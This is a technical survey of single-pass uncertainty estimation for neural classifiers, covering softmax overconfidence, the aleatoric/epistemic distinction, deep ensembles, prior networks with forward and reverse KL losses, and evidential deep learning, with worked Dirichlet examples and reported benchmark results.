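# Single-Pass Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks: Evidential, Prior-Network and Distance-Aware Methods

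## Two kinds of uncertainty and the cost of measuring them

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning measures how far to trust each prediction. A neural-network classifier returns a probability for every class, but these probabilities can be a badly misleading guide to trust when the input is unlike the training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on images of random noise. The network gave its top-ranked digit an average probability of 91% on the noise images, compared with 86% on real digits that it misclassified.

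The usual remedy is to train several networks and check whether their predictions agree, which multiplies the computation required. Single-pass methods are meant to get the same information from one network, run once per input.

### What a class probability leaves out

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_c$ into probabilities:

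$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a lead of 5 for one logit over another means odds of about 148 to 1. The formula does not depend on how close the input is to the training data, and confidence can even rise with distance. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks of ReLUs, units that pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Almost any straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the logits change at constant but different rates, so the largest logit's lead over the rest grows without limit and the top probability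 tends to 1. The proof assumes only the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear coefficients in a region.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. It does not hold for every kind of classifier either. Hein and colleagues also showed that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance to the training points, assign nearly equal class probabilities to inputs far from the data.

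Flat class probabilities do not show why a classifier is uncertain. A digit classifier might reasonably spread its probability over several classes for a scrawled digit that half of all readers would call a 4 and the other half a 9, and also for a photograph of a cat. The digit is uncertain because the classes overlap, and the photograph because it is far outside the training data. Malinin and Gales (2018) made this objection in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* to methods that simply train a network to give flat probabilities on unfamiliar inputs.

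The scrawled digit is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and which more data cannot remove. The photograph is a case of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the learner's lack of knowledge and should shrink as relevant data accumulate. The distinction depends partly on the model. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) give the example of a die roll, whose outcome is random for a coarse model but predictable, in principle, for one with enough microscopic detail.

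Someone who knows that a coin lands heads half the time still cannot predict the next toss, and all of that uncertainty is aleatoric. A first-order distribution, which is a distribution over outcomes, is enough to describe it. Someone who has never seen the coin tossed is also unsure what the probability of heads is. Describing that state takes a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over first-order distributions. If the second-order distribution is concentrated, the learner is sure of the probabilities, even if they are 50/50.

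Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out that a second-order distribution cannot be estimated from a sample of true class probabilities, because those probabilities are fixed for a given input. Training data consist of outcomes, which carry information about the probabilities but are not a sample of them. There is therefore no correct second-order distribution to recover, only a better or worse expression of what the learner knows. Bengs and colleagues call a prediction faithful when it expresses the learner's epistemic uncertainty appropriately, and show that the losses in use for training second-order predictors do not reward faithfulness.

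Without a ground truth, researchers judge an epistemic score by properties it should have. Most of the literature shares two of these. The score should fall as the training set grows, which *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adopts as an explicit principle. It should also be high far from the training data, especially on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data.

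The word "relevant" matters in the definition of epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two regions of inputs. All training data come from region A, where labels are fair coin flips. In region B, every label equals a hidden bit that has no effect in A. Data from A therefore never reduce a learner's uncertainty about B, but a single label from B removes it. The first property thus holds only for data that bear on the input in question, and more examples from the usual source may not bear on it.

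### Disagreement between networks, and its price

A deep ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty from the differences between several networks' predictions. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train M networks with the same architecture, starting from different random weights and presenting the training data in different random orders. They train every network on the full training set because a random resample would contain only about 63% of the distinct examples, and resampling performed worse. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. Training pushes the members towards similar answers on familiar inputs but constrains them little elsewhere, where the hope is that their answers will differ.

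Measuring the scatter takes two standard quantities. The entropy of a distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when K classes share it equally. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

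It is zero only when the two are identical, and it is asymmetric. For $p=(0.5, 0.5)$ and $q=(0.9, 0.1)$ it comes to 0.51 nats in one direction and 0.37 in the other, so the order matters wherever a training loss contains it. If $p_m$ is the prediction of member m and $\bar p$ the average, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members serves as the aleatoric part, and their average divergence from the common prediction as the epistemic part. Suppose that two networks both return (0.5, 0.5). Their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the epistemic part is zero. If one returns (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average prediction and its entropy are unchanged, but 0.64 of the 0.69 nats are now epistemic.

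An ensemble of M networks requires M training runs, though they can proceed in parallel on enough hardware. It also requires storing M sets of weights and running M forward passes for every prediction, a forward pass being one run of an input through a network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend M = 5 as a default, while the benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) in *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods, uses 10. This is often practical for offline analysis but may not be for a vehicle's perception system, which has a fixed computer and a deadline for every camera frame.

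Researchers usually judge methods that need less computation against ensembles, but disagreement among an ensemble's networks is only an estimate of ignorance and can be wrong. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports an experiment with ten networks on growing subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The ensemble's epistemic score should fall as training data is added, but it rose until there were about a thousand images and fell only after that. For networks that fit their training data exactly, Young derives a formula in which the ensemble's spread is leftover noise from the random starting weights, on a scale that a training setting fixes. A single network that reproduced an ensemble's scores perfectly would have the same faults.

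### Getting the answer in one pass

Single-pass methods fall into two families. Methods in the first, such as prior networks, evidential deep learning and posterior networks, train the network to directly output a second-order distribution (a distribution over class probabilities) instead of a single set of class probabilities. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as a sharp distribution on familiar inputs and a flat one on unfamiliar inputs, without the sampling that ensembles need.

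The other family leaves the output as it is, or changes only the last layer, and estimates uncertainty from the network's internal features. All the layers before the output layer form the feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of numbers called its feature vector. If a new input's feature vector lies far from those of the training data, or in a region where they are sparse, the method assigns the input high epistemic uncertainty. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) describes the extra computation at prediction time as negligible. The approach depends on unfamiliar inputs having feature vectors unlike those of the training data, but ordinary training often maps them onto the same features as familiar inputs, a fault known as feature collapse. The two families overlap, since posterior networks use densities in feature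 space to set their second-order distribution.

### The Dirichlet distribution and mutual information

For classification the second-order distribution is nearly always a Dirichlet distribution. Its domain is the set of all probability vectors $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K)$, which for three classes forms a triangle: each corner stands for certainty about one class, and the centre for equal probabilities. One positive number per class, the concentration $\alpha_c$, sets its shape:

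$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_c \Gamma(\alpha_c)} \prod_c \pi_c^{\alpha_c - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c$$

The gamma function Γ, an extension of the factorial, only makes the total probability equal 1. The mean of the distribution, $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, is used as the ordinary class prediction, and the total concentration $\alpha_0$ sets how tightly the distribution clusters around that mean. Multiplying every concentration by the same factor changes the spread but not the prediction, so a Dirichlet can represent the spread separately, which a softmax output cannot do.

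The standard epistemic score for such a distribution is the mutual information between the label y and the probability vector π. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions, the same quantity as an ensemble's epistemic part, with the Dirichlet in place of the M members:

$$I(y;\pi) = H\big(\mathbb{E}[\pi]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi)\big]$$

For a Dirichlet no sampling is necessary, because the average entropy has a closed form. Malinin and Gales write it with the digamma function ψ, the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$:

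$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi)\big] = \sum_c \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_0+1) - \psi(\alpha_c+1)\big)$$

When the concentrations are whole numbers, the difference in brackets is the sum $1/(\alpha_c+1) + \dots + 1/\alpha_0$. For the concentrations (1, 1, 1), this gives an average entropy of 1/2 + 1/3, or 0.833 nats. The mean prediction is one third for each class, so the total entropy is $\ln 3$, or 1.099 nats, and the mutual information is the difference, 0.265 nats. The concentrations (100, 100, 100) have the same mean and therefore the same total entropy, but their average entropy is the sum from 1/101 to 1/300, about 1.095 nats, which leaves a mutual information of only 0.0033 nats.

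| Concentrations | Mean prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.0986 | 0.8333 | 0.2653 |
| (100, 100, 100) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 1.0986 | 1.0953 | 0.0033 |
| (298, 1, 1) | (0.993, 0.003, 0.003) | 0.0447 | 0.0419 | 0.0028 |

The flat distribution (1, 1, 1) is the desired output for the cat photograph, and (100, 100, 100) is the desired output for an input that truly belongs to each of three classes a third of the time. A softmax classifier with the same mean predictions would give identical outputs for both inputs. The last row is an ordinary confident prediction. Its total entropy is a small fraction of the middle row's, but its mutual information is nearly the same because both distributions are narrow.

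The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) gives another interpretation of the mutual information score, as the amount we would learn about the class probabilities from seeing the label. Under Bayes' rule, one observed label adds 1 to the concentration of its class. This raises that class's mean probability from 0.333 to 0.5 if the concentrations start at (1, 1, 1), but only to 0.336 if they start at (100, 100, 100).

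Using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty is a convention that not everyone accepts. A Dirichlet with concentrations of 0.01 puts nearly all its weight at the corners of the triangle, on predictions that are each almost certain but contradict one another. Its mutual information is about 1.07 nats, four times that of the flat distribution. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the terminology, finds the field divided over a similar case. The 0.01 Dirichlet expresses more epistemic uncertainty than the flat one if the term means disagreement among predictions, but little if it depends on how many candidate models remain plausible, since the learner has narrowed them to a few extreme ones.

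### How researchers test the scores

Most papers judge an uncertainty score by how well it detects OOD inputs or wrong predictions. To test OOD detection, the evaluator mixes test inputs from the training source with inputs from another source, such as digits with photographs, and checks whether the score is higher on the inputs from the other source. To test detection of wrong predictions, the evaluator uses only inputs from the training source and checks whether the score is higher where the classifier errs. Epistemic scores are the natural choice for OOD detection. Total uncertainty is better suited to detecting wrong predictions, because a classifier can also err where classes overlap.

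Researchers usually score both tests by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the score ranks a random positive case (a foreign input, or a wrong prediction) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, though Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is not ideal when positives are much rarer than negatives.

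A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match long-run frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% probability are right. This is separate from accuracy. A classifier that gave every digit a probability of 10% on a balanced test set would be perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing. Postels and colleagues use the word more loosely, for how well an uncertainty score tracks a model's performance as its inputs drift from the training data. They argue that OOD detection cannot replace testing this, because a detector can do well at OOD detection without taking the classifier's predictions into account.

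Detecting OOD inputs and wrong predictions requires only a ranking of inputs, so squaring every mutual information score or dividing it by a thousand does not change the AUROC. In the noise experiment, the network gave noise an average top probability of 91%, yet this probability still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because most real digits scored even higher. A faithful measure of epistemic uncertainty must also have the right size, approaching zero when relevant data are plentiful and staying large when they are scarce. A high AUROC is not evidence that a measure does either.

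## Prior networks: training a network to output a Dirichlet distribution

A prior network is a classifier that outputs a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities in a single pass. Malinin and Gales proposed it in 2018 as a substitute for measuring the disagreement among an ensemble's predictions. Ensemble training does not directly control that disagreement, whereas a prior network's training target specifies the spread of its output, and its training data include inputs for which the spread should be large.

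### Three kinds of uncertainty, one of them dropped

The design starts from a finer division than the usual one into aleatoric and epistemic. Malinin and Gales call the aleatoric part data uncertainty and split the rest in two. Model uncertainty concerns which weights θ fit the training data D. Distributional uncertainty arises when a test input comes from a different source than the training data. Each has its own factor in the formula for a prediction:

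$$P(y\mid x,D)=\int\!\!\int \underbrace{P(y\mid\pi)}_{\text{data}}\;\underbrace{p(\pi\mid x,\theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\;\underbrace{p(\theta\mid D)}_{\text{model}}\;d\pi\,d\theta$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training data leave a range of plausible weights, each choice of weights gives a distribution over the class probabilities π for the input x, and each π gives the probability of each label. Ordinary Bayesian treatments lack the middle factor, so they can detect an input unlike the training data only by how much the predictions vary across plausible weights.

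The integral over weights is intractable for a neural network, and approximating it by sampling would bring back the computational load of an ensemble. Malinin and Gales therefore use a single trained set of weights, assuming that it suffices given enough data and suitable regularisation. This removes the model-uncertainty term, leaving a formula that has a term for inputs unlike the training data but none for a shortage of training data.

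### From logits to a Dirichlet

The network's last layer produces logits, and their exponentials become the concentrations, $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$. The mean of the resulting Dirichlet is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the total concentration. This mean equals the softmax output, so every softmax classifier already defines a Dirichlet. But $\alpha_0$ is arbitrary under the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. Adding 3 to every logit multiplies $\alpha_0$ by about 20 without changing that probability.

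Malinin and Gales fix the total concentration by giving the network a complete Dirichlet to imitate for each training input. For a familiar input, the target $\hat\alpha$ is sharp and lies close to the corner of the correct class. Its total concentration is a setting: 1,000 for the digits of MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. For an input from a chosen OOD set, the target $\tilde\alpha$ is the flat Dirichlet, with every concentration equal to 1. The loss adds the two divergences:

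$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\hat\alpha)\,\|\,p(\pi\mid x,\theta)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,p(\pi\mid x,\theta)\big)\big]$$

Because the target total is a setting and not a count, it is the same for a thousand training images as for a million.

The second term requires samples that represent all foreign inputs. No such samples exist, so training uses a substitute. For MNIST, Malinin and Gales generated artificial images from a simple statistical model of the digits, increasing its variance so that the samples fell at the edge of the digit region. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of objects.

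They compared the prior network with an ordinary classifier and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and treats the runs as an ensemble. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the prior network's mutual information detected SVHN, a set of photographed street numbers, with an AUROC of 0.982. The entropy of the class probabilities gave 0.908 for the ordinary classifier and 0.906 for dropout. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the prior network scored 0.943, the ordinary classifier 0.887 and dropout 0.892. The prior network was no better than the ordinary classifier at detecting wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 (0.922 against 0.924), and its error rate was higher (8.5% against 8.0%).

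In these tests the prior network's plain entropy did as well as its mutual information, because the classes hardly overlap and high entropy nearly always means a foreign image. To create overlap, Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to the MNIST digits in both training and testing, then tried to separate them from Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. The ordinary classifier's AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.584. The AUROC for the prior network's mutual information fell to 0.223, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so mutual information was usually higher on the noisy digits than on the Omniglot characters. Differential entropy is largest for a flat Dirichlet and falls when the density gathers anywhere. It was the only measure that still separated the two sets well, with an AUROC of 0.998.

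### Why overlapping classes break the loss

The following year Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, traced the trouble to the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Suppose that inputs of a certain appearance belong to class c with probability $p_c$. The training set contains a single label for each, so the network must imitate a Dirichlet at one corner for some of them and at another corner for others. Averaged over the labels, the loss for a predicted Dirichlet q is

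$$\sum_c p_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(c)})\,\|\,q\big)=\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sum_c p_c\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(c)})\,\Big\|\,q\Big)+\text{const}$$

where $\beta^{(c)}$ is the target for class c, with a concentration of β+1 for that class and 1 for the others. The effective target is a mixture with a peak at every corner in play. This order, the forward KL, heavily penalises a prediction with little density where the target has much. A single Dirichlet must therefore reach all the corners at once, which it can do only by spreading out with a low total concentration. The right answer for such an input is a narrow peak in the middle of the triangle.

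When an input is equally likely to belong to any of three classes and β = 100, the single Dirichlet that best fits the mixture has concentrations of about 0.22 each. Its mutual information is 0.66 nats, two and a half times that of the flat Dirichlet used as the target for out-of-distribution inputs, so mutual information ranks the two in the wrong order. Differential entropy still ranks them correctly because it is lower for density concentrated at the corners than for a flat distribution. This would explain the results on noisy digits.

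Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL. The targets now stand inside the logarithm, and the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in the concentrations, apart from a constant. Averaging over labels therefore averages the concentrations:

$$\sum_c p_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(c)})\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\bar\beta)\big)+\text{const},\qquad \bar\beta_c = 1+\beta p_c$$

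The effective target is a single Dirichlet, centred close to the true class probabilities.

| Training input (three classes, β = 100) | Best-fitting concentrations | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Clear member of class 1, either loss | (101, 1, 1) | 0.008 |
| Three-way toss-up, forward KL | (0.22, 0.22, 0.22) | 0.66 |
| Three-way toss-up, reverse KL | (34.3, 34.3, 34.3) | 0.010 |
| Foreign input, either loss | (1, 1, 1) | 0.265 |

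Malinin and Gales also show that the reverse loss is approximately β times the ordinary cross-entropy plus a term that pulls the total concentration towards β+K, where K is the number of classes. This helps explain why the reverse loss classifies well on its own, while the forward loss needs an added cross-entropy term to be accurate. Shen and colleagues later proved that the prior-network loss and several other evidential losses are versions of one objective.

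The image experiments used VGG-16, a standard 16-layer network, without any extra loss term. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 14.7% with the forward loss, 7.5% with the reverse loss, 8.0% for an ordinary classifier and 6.6% for an ensemble of five. Malinin and Gales report no results for the forward loss on CIFAR-100, where the error rate was 28.1% with the reverse loss, 30.4% for the ordinary classifier and 26.9% for the ensemble. The AUROC figures for OOD detection by mutual information were as follows (LSUN is a set of scene photographs).

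| Trained on | OOD training set | Tested against | Ensemble of five | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.895 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.932 | 0.916 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.903 | 0.924 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.789 | – | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | LSUN | 0.856 | – | 1.000 |
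| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | – | 0.578 |

The ensemble used no foreign images at all, yet in the last row it beat the prior network easily.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. Malinin and Gales generated adversarial images during training and used them in place of the OOD set. For an altered image, the target concentration was 2 for the correct class and 1 for every other class, compared with 101 and 1 for a natural image. The network thus learns to favour the correct class for both kinds of image, but to output a wide Dirichlet for the altered one, so its mutual information can be used to detect the attack.

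In the test, the attacker knew the network and the detection method, and had up to 1,000 steps to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes without changing the others. The joint success rate is the share of attacks that both change the prediction and escape detection, measured at the detection threshold where it equals the share of natural images wrongly flagged. Its maximum is 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the rate reached 0.5 for ordinary networks, adversarially trained networks and their dropout versions, but only 0.25 for the prior network. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

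These attacks targeted only the class probabilities, although the mutual information also depends on the absolute size of the logits. An attack on the whole Dirichlet did worse, possibly because it was harder to optimise, so a cleverer attacker might do better. Malinin and Gales also did not test two well-known strong attacks. They rightly conclude only that a successful attack on a prior network takes considerably more computation.

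### Concentrations below one

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, argue that a network trained with the reverse loss still confuses ambiguous inputs with out-of-distribution ones, because the loss divides the target concentration among the overlapping classes. They compare Dirichlet distributions with concentration parameters (0.01, 0.01, 101.98) and (34, 34, 34). Both sets of parameters sum to 102, but the second distribution has twelve times the mutual information.

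The example overstates the problem, because at the exact minimum of the reverse loss the wrong classes have concentrations of 1, not 0.01, and a clear input has almost the same mutual information as an ambiguous one. But trained networks do not reach the exact minimum, and measurements by Nandy and colleagues support the complaint. On CIFAR-100, the mutual information of a reverse-KL network separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.735, so misclassified inputs tend to get the higher scores meant for foreign inputs.

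Their remedy is to push foreign inputs past the flat distribution, to concentrations below one, where the density gathers at the corners and edges of the triangle. Concentrations of 3 for each of three classes give a mutual information of 0.10 nats, and concentrations of 0.1 give 0.84. Simply changing the OOD target in the reverse loss from 1 to 0.1 made detection worse, because the network often produced some concentrations above one and others below. Nandy and colleagues therefore wrote a new loss, which adds a separate control on the logits to the cross-entropy:

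$$L_{\text{in}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\Big[-\ln p(y\mid x)-\frac{\lambda_{\text{in}}}{K}\sum_c \sigma(z_c)\Big],\qquad L_{\text{out}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_c\ln p_c(x)-\frac{\lambda_{\text{out}}}{K}\sum_c \sigma(z_c)\Big]$$

The sigmoid function σ maps each logit to a value between 0 and 1, which keeps the regularization term from dominating the classification loss. A positive λ_in raises the logits of in-distribution inputs, and a negative λ_out lowers the logits of out-of-distribution inputs. A logit of −5 corresponds to a concentration of about 0.007.

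The table gives AUROC for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 supplied the out-of-distribution training images for the methods that need them. Outlier exposure is an ordinary softmax classifier trained to output equal probabilities for all classes on those images.

| Method | Foreign images in training | Score | TinyImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | no | entropy | 0.714 | 0.750 |
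| Ensemble of three | no | mutual information | 0.696 | 0.734 |
| Outlier exposure | yes | entropy | 0.912 | 0.937 |
| Prior network, reverse KL | yes | mutual information | 0.838 | 0.893 |
| New loss, λ_out positive | yes | mutual information | 0.922 | 0.950 |
| New loss, λ_out zero | yes | mutual information | 0.936 | 0.959 |
| New loss, λ_out negative | yes | mutual information | 0.945 | 0.965 |

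Making λ_out negative, which produces the concentrations below one, adds less than 0.01 to the result obtained with λ_out at zero. Most of the improvement over the reverse-KL network comes from the rest of the new loss. Part of the reason may be that the reverse-KL loss sets an uncertain target even for an unmistakable image. With 100 classes and β = 100, that target has one concentration of 101 and ninety-nine of 1. Its mean probability for the correct class is only about one half, and its mutual information is 0.21 nats, half the flat distribution's 0.42.

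The new loss does not improve the detection of wrong predictions. With the top class probability as the score, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.864, compared with 0.868 for the ordinary classifier. The loss also tends to make differential entropy lower for OOD images than for in-distribution ones, so its AUROC as an OOD score was 0.381 on TinyImageNet. The output is also an odd way to represent ignorance, because it implies that one of the known classes is almost certainly right, whereas an OOD image usually belongs to none of them.

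### How much depends on the OOD training set

The main objection to prior networks is that they learn to recognise the particular OOD set in their training data. The CIFAR-100 results give this objection considerable support. All the methods trained with OOD images far outperform both methods trained without them, and outlier exposure, which doesn't use a Dirichlet distribution, beats the reverse-KL prior network. Much of a prior network's advantage over an ensemble therefore seems to come from the additional data.

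The choice of OOD training set affects the results. The two reverse-KL networks trained on CIFAR-100 had the same basic architecture. Malinin and Gales's network, which used TinyImageNet as its OOD set, detected LSUN perfectly, while Nandy and colleagues' network, which used CIFAR-10, scored 0.893. Other training details may have contributed to the gap. Malinin and Gales's network scored only 0.578 against CIFAR-10, barely better than guessing. They attribute that failure to both the classifier and the OOD set, and suggest using an OOD set that contrasts better with the familiar data.

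Nandy and colleagues tested the objection by training a simple binary classifier to tell the familiar set from the OOD set. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the classifier and their prior network both scored 0.990 on TinyImageNet, and the classifier scored higher on STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, by 0.937 to 0.853. When they swapped the two sets, the prior network scored higher on every test set, including TinyImageNet (0.945 to 0.848) and images of textures (0.852 to 0.654). This may mean that recognising the OOD set is enough when that set is varied, as CIFAR-100 is with its hundred classes, and that the prior network generalises further from a narrow one.

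The best evidence for the defence is the first MNIST experiment, in which the network saw only artificial OOD images in training but detected Omniglot characters, street numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs with AUROCs of at least 0.995. However, small, uniform images of digits are an easy case, and Malinin and Gales left the generation of artificial OOD images for more complex data to others. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) adds that suitable OOD data are often unavailable, and that training on one kind cannot guarantee robustness to the unlimited number of other kinds.

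Training on OOD data has a benefit beyond higher detection scores. In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) compared prior networks with evidential deep learning, a related method that trains only on in-distribution data. In the evidential networks, the total concentration was closely tied to how often the network misclassified each class, which suggests that the epistemic score partly reflected aleatoric uncertainty. In prior networks this link was very weak or absent, and Davies and colleagues attribute the difference to the OOD samples.

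## Evidential classification: class scores read as evidence

Evidential deep learning also trains a network to output a Dirichlet distribution, but it needs only ordinary labelled images, with no OOD set or target Dirichlet. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) treats the network's outputs as amounts of evidence for each class. An input that produces no evidence gets the flat Dirichlet.

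### Belief, evidence and vacuity

Evidential classification takes its vocabulary from subjective logic, a system for reasoning with incomplete opinions. Ordinary class probabilities must sum to 1, so even someone who knows nothing has to divide all the probability among the classes. In subjective logic, an opinion gives each class a belief $b_c$ and assigns the remainder $u$, called the vacuity, to "I don't know", so that $u + \sum_c b_c = 1$.

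To produce such an opinion, Sensoy and colleagues replace the softmax with a function whose output is never negative, in their case a ReLU. Its outputs are the evidence values $e_c$, and the rest is arithmetic:

$$\alpha_c = e_c + 1,\qquad S=\sum_c \alpha_c,\qquad b_c=\frac{e_c}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad p_c=\frac{\alpha_c}{S}$$

S is the total concentration and $p_c$ the mean of the Dirichlet.

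| Evidence | Concentrations | S | Beliefs | Vacuity | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0) | (9, 2, 1) | 12 | (0.667, 0.083, 0) | 0.25 | (0.75, 0.167, 0.083) |
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) |
| (50, 50, 0) | (51, 51, 1) | 103 | (0.485, 0.485, 0) | 0.03 | (0.495, 0.495, 0.010) |

In the first row, the beliefs and the vacuity sum to 1, and adding an equal share of the vacuity to each class's belief turns the belief of 0.667 into a probability of 0.75. The last row shows conflicting evidence. The prediction is split almost evenly between two classes, but the vacuity is low because both classes have plenty of evidence.

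The network's evidence values are outputs of a learned function, and the training loss determines how large they become. They resemble the counts of observed labels in a Bayesian update, but the network does not obtain them by counting.

### The loss and its penalty

The main part of the loss is the squared difference between the label and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet. With $y_c$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, it splits into an error term and a variance term:

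$$L=\sum_c (y_c-p_c)^2+\sum_c\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{S+1}$$

Suppose the evidence is (8, 1, 0) and the first class is correct. The error term is 0.25² + 0.167² + 0.083², or about 0.097. The variance term is (0.188 + 0.139 + 0.076)/13, or about 0.031, which gives a loss of 0.128. Sensoy and colleagues prove that each class's variance is always smaller than its squared error, so fitting the label takes priority over reducing the variance. Adding evidence for the correct class always lowers the error, and so does removing evidence from the leading wrong class. If the label is never in doubt, the loss keeps falling as the evidence for the correct class grows, however large that evidence becomes.

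This part of the loss can leave misleading evidence in place. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. Some sixes contain the same circle. If there are only a few of them, reducing the evidence for 0 would cost more on the zeros than it gained on the sixes, so the network keeps it. They therefore add a penalty for evidence in favour of wrong classes:

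$$\lambda_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big),\qquad \tilde\alpha_c = y_c+(1-y_c)\,\alpha_c$$

The second formula resets the correct class's concentration to 1 before comparing the result with the flat Dirichlet, so that the penalty does not discourage correct evidence. In the example, (9, 2, 1) becomes (1, 2, 1), and the KL divergence is 0.265. At full weight, the penalty for a single unit of misleading evidence is twice as large as the rest of the loss. If the third class were correct, the divergence would be 1.77.

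The weight $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). A full penalty from the start could push the network to a flat output on images it misclassifies early but might learn to classify later.

The method relies on unfamiliar inputs lacking the patterns that the network has learned to treat as evidence. The penalty directly removes the evidence that the network assigns to training images it gets wrong. Davies and colleagues found a link between total concentration and misclassification, and they suspect that the penalty causes it, because evidence for either class is often misleading where two classes overlap. In some of their text-classification experiments, the total concentration alone identified the class as accurately as the classifier did, although a pure measure of ignorance should not contain information about the class.

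### The original experiments

Sensoy and colleagues compared softmax and evidential versions of LeNet, a small image classifier. When they gradually rotated a handwritten 1, the softmax version classified it with high probability as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130. The evidential version's class probabilities dropped sharply after about 50 degrees, and its vacuity rose. On MNIST, the evidential version's accuracy was 99.3%, against 99.4% for the softmax version. When trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, it reached 83%, compared with 76% for the softmax version, 79% for a deep ensemble and 84% for dropout.

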